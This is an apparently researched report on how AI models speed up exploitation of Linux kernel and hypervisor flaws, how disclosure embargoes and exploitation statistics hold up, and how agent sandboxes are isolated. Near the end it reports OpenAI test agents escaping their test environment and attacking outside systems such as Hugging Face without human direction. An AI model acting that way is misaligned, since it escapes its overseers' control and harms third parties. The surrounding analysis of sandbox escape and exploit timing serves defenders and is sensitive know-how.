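Anthropic's Windows result applies most directly to machines that host AI agents, because the target was a server system and the attacker began with an ordinary account. The Firefox result is less relevant to servers, because Xiao and colleagues tested the JavaScript engine on its own, and an attacker would normally need another exploit to escape the browser's sandbox.

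The Android result may understate the risk to Linux servers, because Android turns off many parts of the kernel and tightly restricts what apps can do. Of the 114 flaws that GPT-5.6 failed to trigger, more than 60% required permissions that ordinary apps lacked, and about 20% were in parts of the kernel that Android had turned off. A server that gives customers ordinary accounts may expose more of these flaws, while the exposure of one that runs customers' code in tightly restricted containers could be closer to a phone's.

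How often a new exploit appears matters more than the success rate per flaw. Shehada and Qian's 17 exploits cover a tiny share of 10,301 flaws, but they average one every 59 days. Suppose attackers could build server exploits at the same rate, evenly spaced, and had each one working 14 hours after the fix entered mainline. An operator who needed 31 days to get each fix running everywhere, as OVHcloud did with Januscape, would be exposed for about 30 of every 59 days. An operator who needed ten days would be exposed for about nine. The true rate for servers is unknown, but an attacker doesn't need to exploit most flaws to have a working exploit much of the time.

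Xiao and colleagues note that, besides a working exploit, a real attack requires finding targets, getting the exploit onto them and avoiding detection, all of which take time and money. The first two can be easy on an agent host that accepts new customers. Avoiding detection is harder because a failed exploit may crash the machine and alert the operator, and even the median Android exploit failed once in ten tries. The tests do not show how often attackers already use models this way.

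The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these tests measured how long a model takes to turn a hypervisor patch into a guest-to-host escape. In the closest result, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a previously unknown flaw in a program that runs virtual machines. A customer could easily have used the flaw to crash the host, but the model could not build a working exploit from it.

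Google paid $250,000 for the Januscape exploit, more than a hundred times what Anthropic spent on each Windows kernel exploit, which also suggests that escapes are harder. The two sums are not directly comparable, because Google was also paying for an unknown flaw, which an attacker no longer had to find once the fix was public.

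## Can a fix still be prepared before attackers learn of the flaw?

Developers can still prepare a fix in secret, but they can no longer assume that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. In 2026, two security teams using the same AI model independently found a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, before its developers had released a fix. The Linux developers now tell anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public from the start. Secrecy still helps somewhat, mostly when distributions use the time to prepare their packages.

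### What an embargo is for

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's developers and agrees with them on a date to make it public. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret until then. If this works, users can install a fix on the day attackers first learn of it.

A Linux flaw can go through two embargoes, one with the kernel's security team and one on the distributions' private mailing list. The Openwall project runs the list, whose 20 members include Red Hat, Ubuntu, Debian and the teams behind Amazon's and Microsoft's versions of Linux. Under the rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, an embargo on this list can last at most 14 days and should preferably last less than 7. The reporter must then publish enough detail for everyone else to fix the flaw, but may hold back an exploit for up to 30 more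 days. Openwall suggests matching this delay to the time someone else would need to write an exploit. In the Windows and Android tests, models usually needed less than a day to write one.

Members of the list normally treat a flaw as public once its fix is in public source code. They make an exception for recent Linux kernel fixes that don't look like security fixes, so the embargo often covers only the explanation. The embargo works only if attackers don't recognise the change as a security fix. SiCk recognised one of the Dirty Frag fixes, and GPT-5.6 can screen kernel fixes for about 61 cents each.

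### How likely is a second finder?

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated in 2017 that outsiders find about 5.7% of privately held flaws again each year. If that rate is constant, the chance that somebody finds a given flaw again within t days is

1 − (1 − 0.057)^(t/365)

At RAND's rate, keeping a flaw secret for a week adds almost no risk, because the chance that someone else finds it in that time is 0.11%, or about one in 900. Openwall (2026) lists 139 embargoes from January to October 2026, which lasted 8.6 days on average. If each covered one flaw, the same rate would predict about 0.2 rediscoveries among all of them.

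But the estimate is based on a private collection of exploits, and collectors probably prefer flaws that others would struggle to find. It also dates from before AI models could search code on their own.

The PHP case fits these odds badly. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced a timeline from the security company Wiz. According to the timeline, Wiz found the first of two flaws on 19 August using several AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's developers released the fixes on 21 October. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits another security company, Calif, with using GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw, and describes Wiz's discovery as independent. At RAND's rate, the chance of a second finder in those 63 days would have been about 1%.

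One case is weak evidence, because a flaw that only one team finds wouldn't be reported in this way. But sharing a model may have made rediscovery more common, because people who ask it similar questions about the same code will often get similar answers. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security list, Tarreau (2026) quotes another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, who concludes from this that developers should consider flaws found this way to be publicly known already.

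### OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws

A single company can now find hundreds of these flaws at once. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (4 November 2026) describes a system of AI agents that searched the Linux kernel for flaws, checked them, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them and wrote patches. One run cost $1.2 million and produced 948 validated flaws that allow local privilege escalation. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw and reports that the agents, which used an unreleased model, built a working exploit for each one.

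That is less than Shehada and Qian spent on each Android exploit, although the targets differed and their model started from published fixes. An attacker with a model like OpenAI's would not need a published fix to work from.

Embargoes were not designed to handle this many flaws. Even at RAND's rate, outsiders would rediscover about one of the 948 flaws every week. The total is also almost seven times the number of reports the distributions' lists received in ten months, although some reports covered several flaws.

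Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed. This is a poor measure of rediscovery, because Linux's rules allow people to report AI-found bugs on public mailing lists, and some of the discussion could have been about OpenAI's own reports. If other people had independently found all of the flaws under discussion, about 316, RAND's 5.7% would be far too low. OpenAI gives no figure in its summary of the run for flaws that others had already found.

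Some people on oss-security think the danger of rediscovery is overstated. Stanley, in the same discussion as Tarreau, lists the objection that public AI services are slow and expensive. On this view, warning that someone else could find a flaw with the same model is like warning that anyone with enough time and money could find any flaw. OpenAI's costs partly support this objection. An attacker looking for one particular flaw, with no hint of where it is, might have to search much of the kernel, which could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But an attacker with a hint can search a much smaller area, and one who only wants control of a machine can use whichever flaw turns up first.

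### Is a rumour enough?

Madhavapeddy (2026) argues in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that an attacker now needs only a vague hint. Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, had to fix a flaw in one of its web libraries in August. Before studying the fix in detail, Madhavapeddy told an AI agent which code to examine and the general kind of flaw to look for. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused, but a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek found several related flaws, and the agent wrote a working exploit in under a minute.

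If Madhavapeddy is right, developers can expose a flaw without revealing any details. Someone could learn where to look from a question on a mailing list or an odd change in a public repository. Developers have traditionally protected users by withholding a flaw's details, but this works only if outsiders can't easily deduce them.

About ten minutes after Madhavapeddy posted the proposed fix for public review, attack attempts that matched the flaw began to arrive at Madhavapeddy's website. This is weaker support for the argument because the fix was already public. The timing may also be a coincidence, since automated scanners try common attacks on websites all day.

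The library flaw was much simpler than most kernel flaws. None of the kernel tests in the previous section measured how much a vague hint helps. Even after locating a kernel flaw, a model may need many hours to build an exploit. So the argument is convincing for simple web software, and plausible but untested for kernels.

### How maintainers have responded

Developers also have far more reports to deal with, which makes flaws harder to keep secret. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). About three quarters of them contained something worth looking at. While a report waits in a queue, someone else has more time to find the same flaw. PHP's developers took 28 days to acknowledge Wiz's reports and another 30 to release a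 fix.

The Linux developers have responded by adopting the rule Tarreau proposed, which drops secrecy for bugs found with AI. The Linux kernel documentation says the rule applies even if the finder has good reasons to think nobody else knows about the bug. The developers release fixes for publicly known bugs immediately, so the security team's embargo no longer covers bugs found with AI.

The developers encourage reporters to name the files and functions where they suspect the bug is, though reporters must still withhold the program that triggers it. An attacker can learn much more from such a public report than from a rumour, and can start searching for the bug before there is any fix to study. The developers justify this policy by saying that other researchers keep finding the same bugs anyway, but they base that claim on the security team's own experience, and the documentation includes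 no count of these repeat findings.

Linux flaws still reach the distributions under embargo. Their list received ten flaws, including Januscape and Zapscape, between June and October 2026, after the rule had taken effect. These embargoes were much shorter than earlier ones, according to the dates in the 2026 list and in Openwall (2025).

| Embargoes on the distributions' lists | Number | Median length |
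|---|---|---|
| All software, January–July 2025 | 44 | 7.0 days |
| All software, January–October 2026 | 139 | 6.7 days |
| Linux only, January–July 2025 | 4 | 14.8 days |
| Linux only, January–May 2026 | 7 | 14.2 days |
| Linux only, June–October 2026 | 10 | 5.0 days |

The Linux sample is small, and at least three of the ten recent embargoes came from Hyunwoo Kim, who tends to ask for five days, so the change may partly reflect one researcher's habits. Embargoes for software in general have hardly shortened, though the lists handled about twice as many in the first seven months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025.

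Some embargoes ended early. The Dirty Frag embargo lasted four hours instead of five days. Another Linux flaw, which the reporter had planned to announce on 20 May, became public on 15 May, less than three and a half hours after the distributions learned of it. The longest embargo of the year lasted almost 58 days and covered a report that appeared on the public list under the heading "AI slop".

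Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer in the same discussion, lists the developers of three programs that look up internet addresses (BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS) among those who seem to agree that embargoes on AI-found flaws are pointless. The BIND and Unbound developers still gave the distributions one or two days' notice throughout 2026, much as BIND's had done in 2025.

Tarreau prefers to release fixes quickly and quietly, leaving unnecessary details out of the public description of the change. Tarreau writes that "embargoes now play against security" because, while the developers wait, users remain exposed to anyone who finds the same problem. Tarreau also argues that attackers don't need the strongest models, because a determined person can run a small one several times.

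Yves-Alexis Perez, quoted in Greg KH (2026), objects that distributions and users can also easily miss quiet fixes. Greg KH expects new European Union rules to help, because from the end of 2027 projects will have to report their security fixes, and distributions can follow those reports. Until then, vague descriptions may harm defenders more than attackers. Pu and colleagues' model triggered nearly half of the flaws that had vague descriptions, while a distribution with limited staff may never look at a fix described that way.

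A company that controls its users' updates can try to get the fix to them before outsiders see the source code. Madhavapeddy says Google does this with Chrome by prioritizing delivery to users over changes to the public code repository. Outsiders can still compare the old and new programs, as Xiao and colleagues' model did with Windows, but by the time they can, users have the update.

Preparing a fix before attackers learn of the flaw would be difficult for Linux, because kernel developers review changes in public and many distributions have to adapt each fix. The kernel's licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to make the source available. A cloud company could keep a fix private on its own servers, but only if it knew about the flaw. Madhavapeddy has the same problem with OCaml, whose developers don't control the machines that run it. A reader's comment under Schneier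 (2026), *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, lists Madhavapeddy's proposals for smaller projects, which include developing fixes privately, releasing continuously and blocking attacks in the network before they reach the vulnerable program.

### What an embargo still buys

Suppose a distribution needs five days to prepare a package, and an operator needs another ten to install it everywhere. If the developers publish the fix immediately, attackers can study it for 15 days before the operator's last machine is patched. If a five-day embargo holds without leaks, attackers have only ten days. The operator finishes on the same day either way.

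Whether a fix is ready in time depends on whether the distribution uses its advance warning. Openwall's records show that the distributions heard about Januscape on 1 July, five days before it became public and three days before the stable kernels contained the fix. Ubuntu is on the list that received the warning, yet ten days later Canonical still listed its fixes as pending. In the PHP case, the developers did not acknowledge the reports during the first four weeks of secrecy.

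An embargo also delays operators who could have protected themselves at once. Some build their own kernels, and others could have switched off the vulnerable part if they had known about it. If a criminal has already found the flaw, these operators remain exposed while the attacks continue.

Large companies can benefit most from early notice, as DigitalOcean did with its AMD hosts. OpenAI reports that partners including Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare protections for PHP before the disclosure. Such protections can also cover smaller websites that use the same services.

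The distributions' list gives large operators much less of an advantage, at least officially. Amazon's Linux team is not allowed to share what it learns there with the rest of Amazon or quietly install the fix on customers' hosts. Openwall allows members to protect their own infrastructure early only in rare, extreme cases, and only the parts most essential to their users' security. Membership is also open only to distributions with users outside their own organisation, so a company such as Cloudflare would not qualify by building kernels for its own servers.

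The case against immediate disclosure is strongest for operators who patch slowly. With Copy Fail, a working exploit came out before most distributions had a repaired kernel. An extra week of secrecy would not have protected a company that takes months to restart its servers, but it could have given faster operators a fix to install on the first day.

### When exposure now begins

An attacker who uses a model to screen kernel changes can start work when the patch gap begins, without waiting for an announcement. For Januscape, such an attacker could have started 20 days before the announcement, while the stable kernels got the fix only two days before it.

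When people find a bug with AI and report it publicly, the danger can begin before the patch gap does, because anyone can read the report before a fix exists. Until there is a fix, operators can only switch off the vulnerable part, if they know which one it is, or rely on another layer of protection.

When a flaw is reported in secret, it is harder to tell when attackers could first have exploited it, because nobody knows who else has found it. PHP's patch gap began on 21 October, 58 days after Wiz reported the flaws to PHP's developers. An operator who installed the update within an hour of its release would still have been vulnerable for those 58 days to anyone else who had found the flaws.

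## Are real attacks coming sooner after disclosure?

Public records show no clear change in how soon attackers strike after disclosure, although AI models can now build exploits within hours of a fix. Two widely quoted figures suggest that attacks are coming sooner. Mandiant, the Google company that investigates break-ins, estimates that the first attack on a flaw came an average of 7 days before its patch in 2025, compared with 63 days after it in 2018–19. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that new flaws reached the KEV catalogue in a median of 5 days in 2025, down from 8.5 a year earlier. But *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the US standards institute NIST, found no trend in the same catalogue from 2022 to 2026. The results differ mostly because each group counts differently.

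### How an average becomes negative

Mandiant measures the time from a patch's release to the first observed attack. Duo's *Attackers Are Getting Faster at Exploiting Flaws* gives Mandiant's averages up to 2022, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives those for 2024 and 2025.

| Period | Average time from patch to first attack | Share of zero-days |
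|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 58% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | 61% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – |

The average includes zero-days. An attack 20 days before the patch counts as −20 days, so the average for a year is

(1 − z) × a − z × b

where z is the share of zero-days, a is the average number of days from the patch to the first attack on an N-day, and b is the average number of days by which attacks on zero-days precede the patch.

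Suppose two years each have ten exploited flaws. In both years, attackers first use the N-days 20 days after the patch and the zero-days 20 days before it. The first year has four zero-days, so the average time from patch to first use is (6 × 20 − 4 × 20) / 10 = 4 days. The second year has seven, so the average drops to −8 days, even though attackers haven't become faster at exploiting either kind of flaw.

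Only *a* depends on how quickly attackers learn from patches. The average can also fall because attackers use more zero-days, investigators trace zero-day attacks further back, or vendors take longer to release a patch. Kutscher (2026) concludes from the −7 in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists. That is a serious problem, but models that reverse-engineer patches don't contribute to it, because there is no patch yet for them to work from.

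The figures for N-days alone are much steadier. Mandiant's *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) covers 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019. Attackers first used 42% of them after the patch, including 12% of the 60 within a week and another 15% within a month, so about 29% of the N-days were attacked within a week and 64% within a month. For 2023, CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* (2024) gives 29% and 56%. Mandiant's average time to exploit therefore fell from 63 days to 5 while the share of N-days attacked in the first week or month did not rise. The samples are small, with roughly 25 N-days in the first study and 41 in the second, so they could hide a moderate change.

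Very late first attacks did become rarer in 2023. In earlier years, attackers waited more than six months to use at least a quarter of the flaws. In 2023 they waited that long for only two N-days. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* attributes the lower average in 2023 partly to faster attacks on N-days and the larger share of zero-days.

The choice of flaws probably explains some of this. Metrick and colleagues included old flaws that attackers first used during the study period, such as two with identifiers from 2010 and 2012. In a sample of 60, a single flaw attacked eight years after its patch would add 49 days to the average. Metrick and colleagues give no average themselves, so it is unclear whether the 63 days include such cases. The 2023 figures could not include any, because they cover only flaws disclosed that year, according to *Analysis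 of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on a Google forum.

Some of the fall may still be real. The average dropped from 44 days to 32 while the share of zero-days barely moved, and the Mandiant researchers whom Duo quotes read this as a steady downward trend. But AI is very unlikely to have caused it, because 58 days of the 70-day fall had happened by 2023, and Fang and colleagues didn't report GPT-4 exploiting fairly easy published flaws until April 2024.

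### Why the same catalogue gives two trends

Lbath and colleagues measured the time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing in the KEV catalogue, counting only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days. The median was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and CISA listed 24% to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day the CVE record was published. Neither figure showed a trend. The 2026 figures cover records published up to mid-July, so that every flaw had a full 90 days in which it could be listed.

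The limit makes the years comparable. Without it, attackers would seem to exploit recent flaws faster, because the slower attacks on those flaws have not happened yet.

Rapid7 seems to have set no such limit. Its median for 2024 is 8.5 days, which means at least half of the flaws took that long or less. If the rest had taken at most 90 days, the average could not have been higher than about 49 days. But Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts the average at 61 days, so some flaws must have taken longer than 90. If Rapid7 grouped flaws by publication year, those from 2025 had one year less in which to be listed late, which would explain part of the fall to a median of 5 days and an average of 28.5. The new median is still at the upper end of the range that Lbath and colleagues found.

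The "Zero Day Clock", a chart that *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces, has the same problem in a more extreme form. It shows the average time to exploit falling from 2.3 years for flaws published in 2018 to about 3 hours for those published in 2026. The data end on 1 July 2026, so a flaw published on 1 June could have a delay of at most 30 days, while one published in 2018 could have a delay of eight years.

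The clock also measures the time from disclosure to the first public exploit code, which may appear long before an attack or without one. Lbath and colleagues measured the same interval, using only records with at least 104 days of follow-up. The median was 5 days in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025, so if anything, public exploit code is appearing later.

### More flaws, but about as many early attacks

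The steady timing is more surprising given how many more flaws there are. New CVE records rose from 39,638 in January to October 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count almost quadrupled during 2026, reaching 16,949 in October. The share of scored records rated high or critical in severity also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026.

AI probably caused much of this increase, but the records don't show how much. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of them list an AI system as the finder, and Lbath and colleagues treat that as a minimum because most records list no tool.

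Attacks have not grown as fast as the number of disclosed flaws. VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own, larger list of exploited flaws, added 495 in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while CVE records grew by 45%, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). About 200 of the flaws published in that half-year were attacked within 31 days, in line with 2024 and 2025.

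The share of VulnCheck's additions with evidence of an attack on or before the day of the CVE record rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 28.96% in 2025, according to its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). It fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, according to Garrity.

Garrity's median time from CVE record to evidence of an attack did fall, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but most of the change was probably among flaws that had been public for more than a month. The number of attacks in the first month held steady, and the share by the first day fell. If attackers had started turning patches into exploits within hours, attacks should have increased in the first few days. Garrity's median is much longer than CISA's because it has no 90-day limit and includes flaws that are years old.

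In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tested whether a surge of disclosures leads to more attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large US companies so that they could search their own software for flaws. The 13 that Mosk studied then disclosed far more flaws. Mosk compared them with other large software companies, counting attacks within the same fixed period after each disclosure.

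Of these companies' flaws disclosed each month, attackers used about 6.5 within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. That figure includes flaws already under attack when they became public. Separate counts of zero-days and N-days did not change significantly either. Mosk cautions that the data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

Public exploit code, by contrast, rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. If so, a company gains little safety from most new flaws going unused, because attackers would give high priority to a flaw that lets them control a shared server.

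### When does an attack enter the record?

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) explains that CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only if it has evidence of real attacks and owners can do something about the flaw, such as install a patch. A zero-day that criminals have used for 60 days may therefore enter the catalogue on the day of its patch. Mandiant would count that case as −60 days, while Lbath and colleagues would count it as about zero. A rise in long-running zero-day attacks could therefore lower Mandiant's average every year while the CISA figures stayed flat.

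CISA's dates also can't show changes of a few hours. The agency lists a flaw only after somebody notices an attack, reports it and convinces the agency. If attackers used to need three days to build an exploit and now need three hours, CISA could still list the flaw on day 5.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) show in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* that few of the dates given for a flaw's first exploitation record an actual attack. At CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, they collected the earliest public evidence of exploitation for 3,756 flaws. About two thirds of the dates were the day a catalogue listed the flaw. More than a thousand fell on days when a catalogue gained a large batch of entries, such as the 287 flaws that CISA listed when it opened its catalogue in November 2021. In a first version of their data, 40% of the supposed attack dates were actually the dates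 on which somebody had published an exploit.

Only 590 of the flaws had both a patch date and an attack date. After Bonhomme and Dulaunoy removed the batches and the cases where they could not tell which came first, the patch came after the recorded attack in 59 cases, by a median of 7.6 days. In 307 cases the patch came first, by a median of 188 days. They warn that the 188-day figure mostly reflects catalogues listing old flaws late, so it doesn't mean attackers typically waited half a year.

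How soon an attack becomes known also depends on the product. For flaws in software from large US companies, Mosk found that the first public evidence of an attack typically appeared on the day of disclosure. For flaws in Chinese products, mostly routers and cameras, it appeared a median of 175 days after disclosure. CISA listed only 6% of the exploited flaws in these Chinese products. Mosk concludes that attacks on Chinese products become known later but are no rarer.

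### Attacks on kernels and hypervisors

Most of the flaws behind these totals are in other kinds of software. Content management systems, the programs that run many websites, accounted for a third of VulnCheck's additions in early 2026, and attackers also often targeted routers and firewalls. Attackers can reach these systems directly over the internet, but to use a local kernel flaw they must first be able to run a program on the machine.

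This makes kernel attacks much harder to observe. Of the 3,756 attack dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected, 875 came from first-hand observation, nearly all of it by decoy machines that the Shadowserver Foundation runs on the internet. A decoy records attempts to attack it from outside. It would record a local privilege escalation only if the attacker got in, needed more control and tried the kernel exploit there. An intruder who only wants to mine cryptocurrency may never try one.

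Investigators can also miss the step. Mandiant found that 32% of the break-ins it investigated in 2025 began with an exploit, but that figure covers only how intruders first got in. An intruder who then gains root can delete the logs that would show how. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed in network devices for nearly 400 days, while a typical company keeps its logs for 90 days. On an agent host, the attacker might also be a paying customer whose programs look like everyone else's until one of them takes over the machine.

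Criminals can often attack hypervisors without exploiting a software flaw. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups encrypt the storage beneath a hypervisor, which disables all of its virtual machines at once. Some get administrator accounts by abusing badly configured login systems. Such an attack does as much damage as a guest-to-host escape, but lists of exploited vulnerabilities don't include it.

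The first reports of attacks using Copy Fail came a day after its disclosure, but the attackers presumably used the exploit that Theori had just published. The case is therefore poor evidence of how fast they could have built their own.

Local attacks were already this fast in 2018. Metrick and colleagues list a possible attack on a Windows flaw, CVE-2018-8440, two days after exploit code became public. That flaw was also a local privilege escalation.

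The three ESXi flaws that Broadcom fixed in March 2025 show how much long-running zero-days can lower an average. CISA listed the worst of them in the month of the fix, so it looks like a quick case in the catalogue. If attackers had used all three since February 2024, the date Huntress suggests for the attack programs, each would count as about −370 days. In a sample of 138 flaws, the size of Mandiant's for 2023, they would lower the average by 8 days. That is more than the fall from 2023 to 2024, and it would have nothing to do with patches or AI.

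A Linux fix is public before its CVE record exists, by three weeks in Copy Fail's case. Statistics that start from the record would count an attack during that time as a zero-day, although it would be the kind of N-day attack that models make easier. VulnCheck's share of attacks on or before the day of the record therefore includes both kinds of attack. That share has not risen overall since 2024, but a few dozen more attacks on Linux would be hard to see among hundreds of flaws in website plugins.

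### What attackers have done with AI

Attackers use AI, sometimes to exploit flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite three first-hand reports of this. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign run largely by AI. In May 2026, Google's threat researchers reported that attackers were using AI to exploit flaws and gain access. In September, the security company Gambit described AI agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers for about $25 each. Lbath and colleagues reviewed more than 50,000 sources on AI and security and found none that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to such agents.

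Most of the other documented uses are more modest. Kutscher describes malicious programs that try to avoid detection by querying a language model while they run, and another that searches the victim's machine for AI tools it can use. But Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became "the direct result of AI". The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) found that AI-enabled attacks were more visible in the first half of 2026 but mostly supplemented established methods.

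Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) attributes the faster attacks in Rapid7's data to AI. Rapid7 calls AI an accelerant, but it mainly lists uses such as phishing, gathering information about targets and fixing malicious scripts. The timing figures come from catalogue dates, which cannot show whether an attacker used AI.

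More public exploit code doesn't prove that attackers have become more capable either. VulnCheck (2026) counted over 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025 and attributes much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which did not work.

The clearest case of AI agents finding and using unknown flaws against real companies began in an OpenAI test. In July 2026, the agents broke out of their test environment. Over days to weeks, they attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without human direction. Hugging Face and the independent evaluator METR confirmed the incident. It shows that agents can do this outside the laboratory, but no criminals were involved, and most would have had no access to such a system.

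The PHP flaw may be a later sign that attacks are coming sooner. Lbath and colleagues report attempts to exploit it in October 2026 before its embargo ended, and Amazon detected exploitation on its decoys before the public disclosure. Nobody has shown that the attackers found the flaw with AI. They could instead have heard about it from someone involved or seen an early version of the fix. The case came too late to affect the timing figures in this section.

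### Two explanations for the steady record

The simpler explanation is that few attackers yet use these systems at scale. Attackers had little opportunity to do so before August 2026, when GLM-5.3 became the first downloadable model with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. VulnCheck's latest figures end in June, and Lbath and colleagues' figures cover flaws published up to mid-July. Much of the evidence that timing has held steady therefore comes from a period when criminals could not easily get the strongest models.

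Many attackers may also not need faster exploits. Rapid7 traced 43.9% of the incidents it handled in 2025 to valid accounts without a second login step. An intruder who can get in with a stolen password has little reason to spend $2,000 on a new kernel exploit that will be useful for a few weeks. Old exploits also keep working, because organisations fully patched only about a quarter of the KEV flaws that Verizon studied.

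The other explanation is that attackers are already faster but the catalogues don't show it. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws against its decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Two of the unlisted flaws were in Langflow, a program for building AI agents. Attackers used them to break in, steal login details and try to move on to other machines. Since CISA's catalogue omits flaws that a private company saw exploited on its own machines, it probably omits many more that are exploited where nobody is watching.

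Lbath and colleagues add a third possibility, that defenders have kept up with a larger number of more severe flaws. They conclude that public records are not yet enough to distinguish between these explanations.

For software that attackers reach over the internet, limited use of AI seems the better explanation. Decoys cover such software fairly well, and a large wave of faster attacks should have raised VulnCheck's count for the first month, regardless of what CISA listed. For kernels and hypervisors, it is more likely that attacks went unrecorded, because few of these sources could have detected them. If a customer of an agent service had used a model in June 2026 to build an exploit from a mainline fix and gain root on one host, the attack would probably not appear in any of these figures unless the company noticed and reported it.

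## What does an unpatched flaw put at risk on a machine that hosts agents?

When AI agents from different customers share a kernel, one unpatched kernel flaw can expose every customer. Daytona rents out sandboxes, which are isolated spaces where agents can run commands. After the kernel flaw Copy Fail was disclosed, Daytona found that a program in one sandbox could have changed files that neighbouring sandboxes were using. Sandboxes with their own kernels mostly avoid this danger, but their operators have to patch more layers of software. Every sandbox also depends on services outside it, which can have flaws too.

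### How companies host agents

An agent that writes software needs somewhere to run it, usually a sandbox that the provider starts from a saved template. The agent installs packages and runs commands in the sandbox, and the provider deletes or pauses it when the task is over. On AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, each user session gets its own microVM. When the session ends, AWS shuts down the microVM and clears its memory, according to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*. Users wait while a sandbox starts, and a running one takes up memory even when idle, so providers want to start sandboxes quickly and fit many on each machine. In *Best microVM Sandboxes for AI Code Execution*, Modal, which rents out computing power for AI, advertises room for up to a million sandboxes at once.

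Usually nobody reads the code before an agent runs it. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, a guide to isolating programs on the company's container service GKE, lists unsupervised agents among the workloads that make a shared system more vulnerable, along with web hosts whose customers upload their own programs.

Agents often have root inside the sandbox because they may need it to install software. Daytona's *Isolation* describes containers in which code runs as root "without affecting the runner" (the host). This is true only while the host's kernel has no flaw that lets a program escape its container. One condition for exploiting Januscape was root inside a virtual machine, which many customers of agent services would have had from the start.

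A host can hold the source code, data and login details of many customers. It also needs its own credentials to communicate with the provider's management system. Daytona had limited each host's credentials to managing the sandboxes on that host, but it still replaced all of them after Copy Fail as a precaution.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls. In a container, these calls go straight to the host's kernel, although the container software can block some. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* describes every kind of isolation as a way to limit untrusted code's access to the kernel's roughly 40 million lines of code.

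gVisor, an open-source program from Google, puts a second kernel between the customer's code and the host. It runs as an ordinary program and answers system calls itself. If a customer's program asks for its own process number, for example, gVisor looks the number up in its own table without involving the host's kernel. Other requests, such as reading a file, may require help from the host. gVisor then makes a new request instead of passing on the customer's, and it can make only a small set of requests. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, this second restriction protects the host if somebody takes over gVisor itself. An attacker would then normally need another flaw, in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor can reach.

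In a microVM, the customer's code uses the microVM's own kernel, called the guest kernel. On the host, KVM keeps the microVM's memory separate, and a program such as Firecracker provides its virtual disk and network card. Operators can add Firecracker's companion program, the jailer, to restrict what Firecracker can do. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the jailer as a second line of defence in case a user escapes from the microVM.

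| | Container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that the customer's code uses | The host's | gVisor's own | A separate Linux kernel |
| What a typical Linux kernel flaw gives an attacker | Possible control of the host and every sandbox on it | Usually nothing, because the code cannot reach the flaw | Control of one sandbox |
| Software to keep patched | Host kernel, container software | Host kernel, container software, gVisor | Host kernel including KVM, Firecracker or its equivalent, guest kernels |
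| Main cost | Weakest isolation | Slow for programs that make many system calls, and some software does not work | More memory, and often no access to AI chips |

Operators have to patch the host's kernel in all three designs. With gVisor or microVMs, many kernel flaws are less urgent because customers' code cannot reach them directly. But Firecracker's developers warn that safe sharing between customers still depends on a well-configured Linux host. gVisor also relies on the host for protection against processor flaws, such as the AMD weakness that made DigitalOcean restart 1,600 hosts.

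The isolation software has flaws too. In January 2026, AWS announced a flaw in the jailer that could let someone overwrite files on the host. AWS (2026) later released a fix for a Firecracker flaw that Anthropic had reported. Under certain conditions, someone with root in a microVM might have used that flaw to run code on the host. It affected only installations with an optional feature turned on, and AWS reported that none of its own services were vulnerable.

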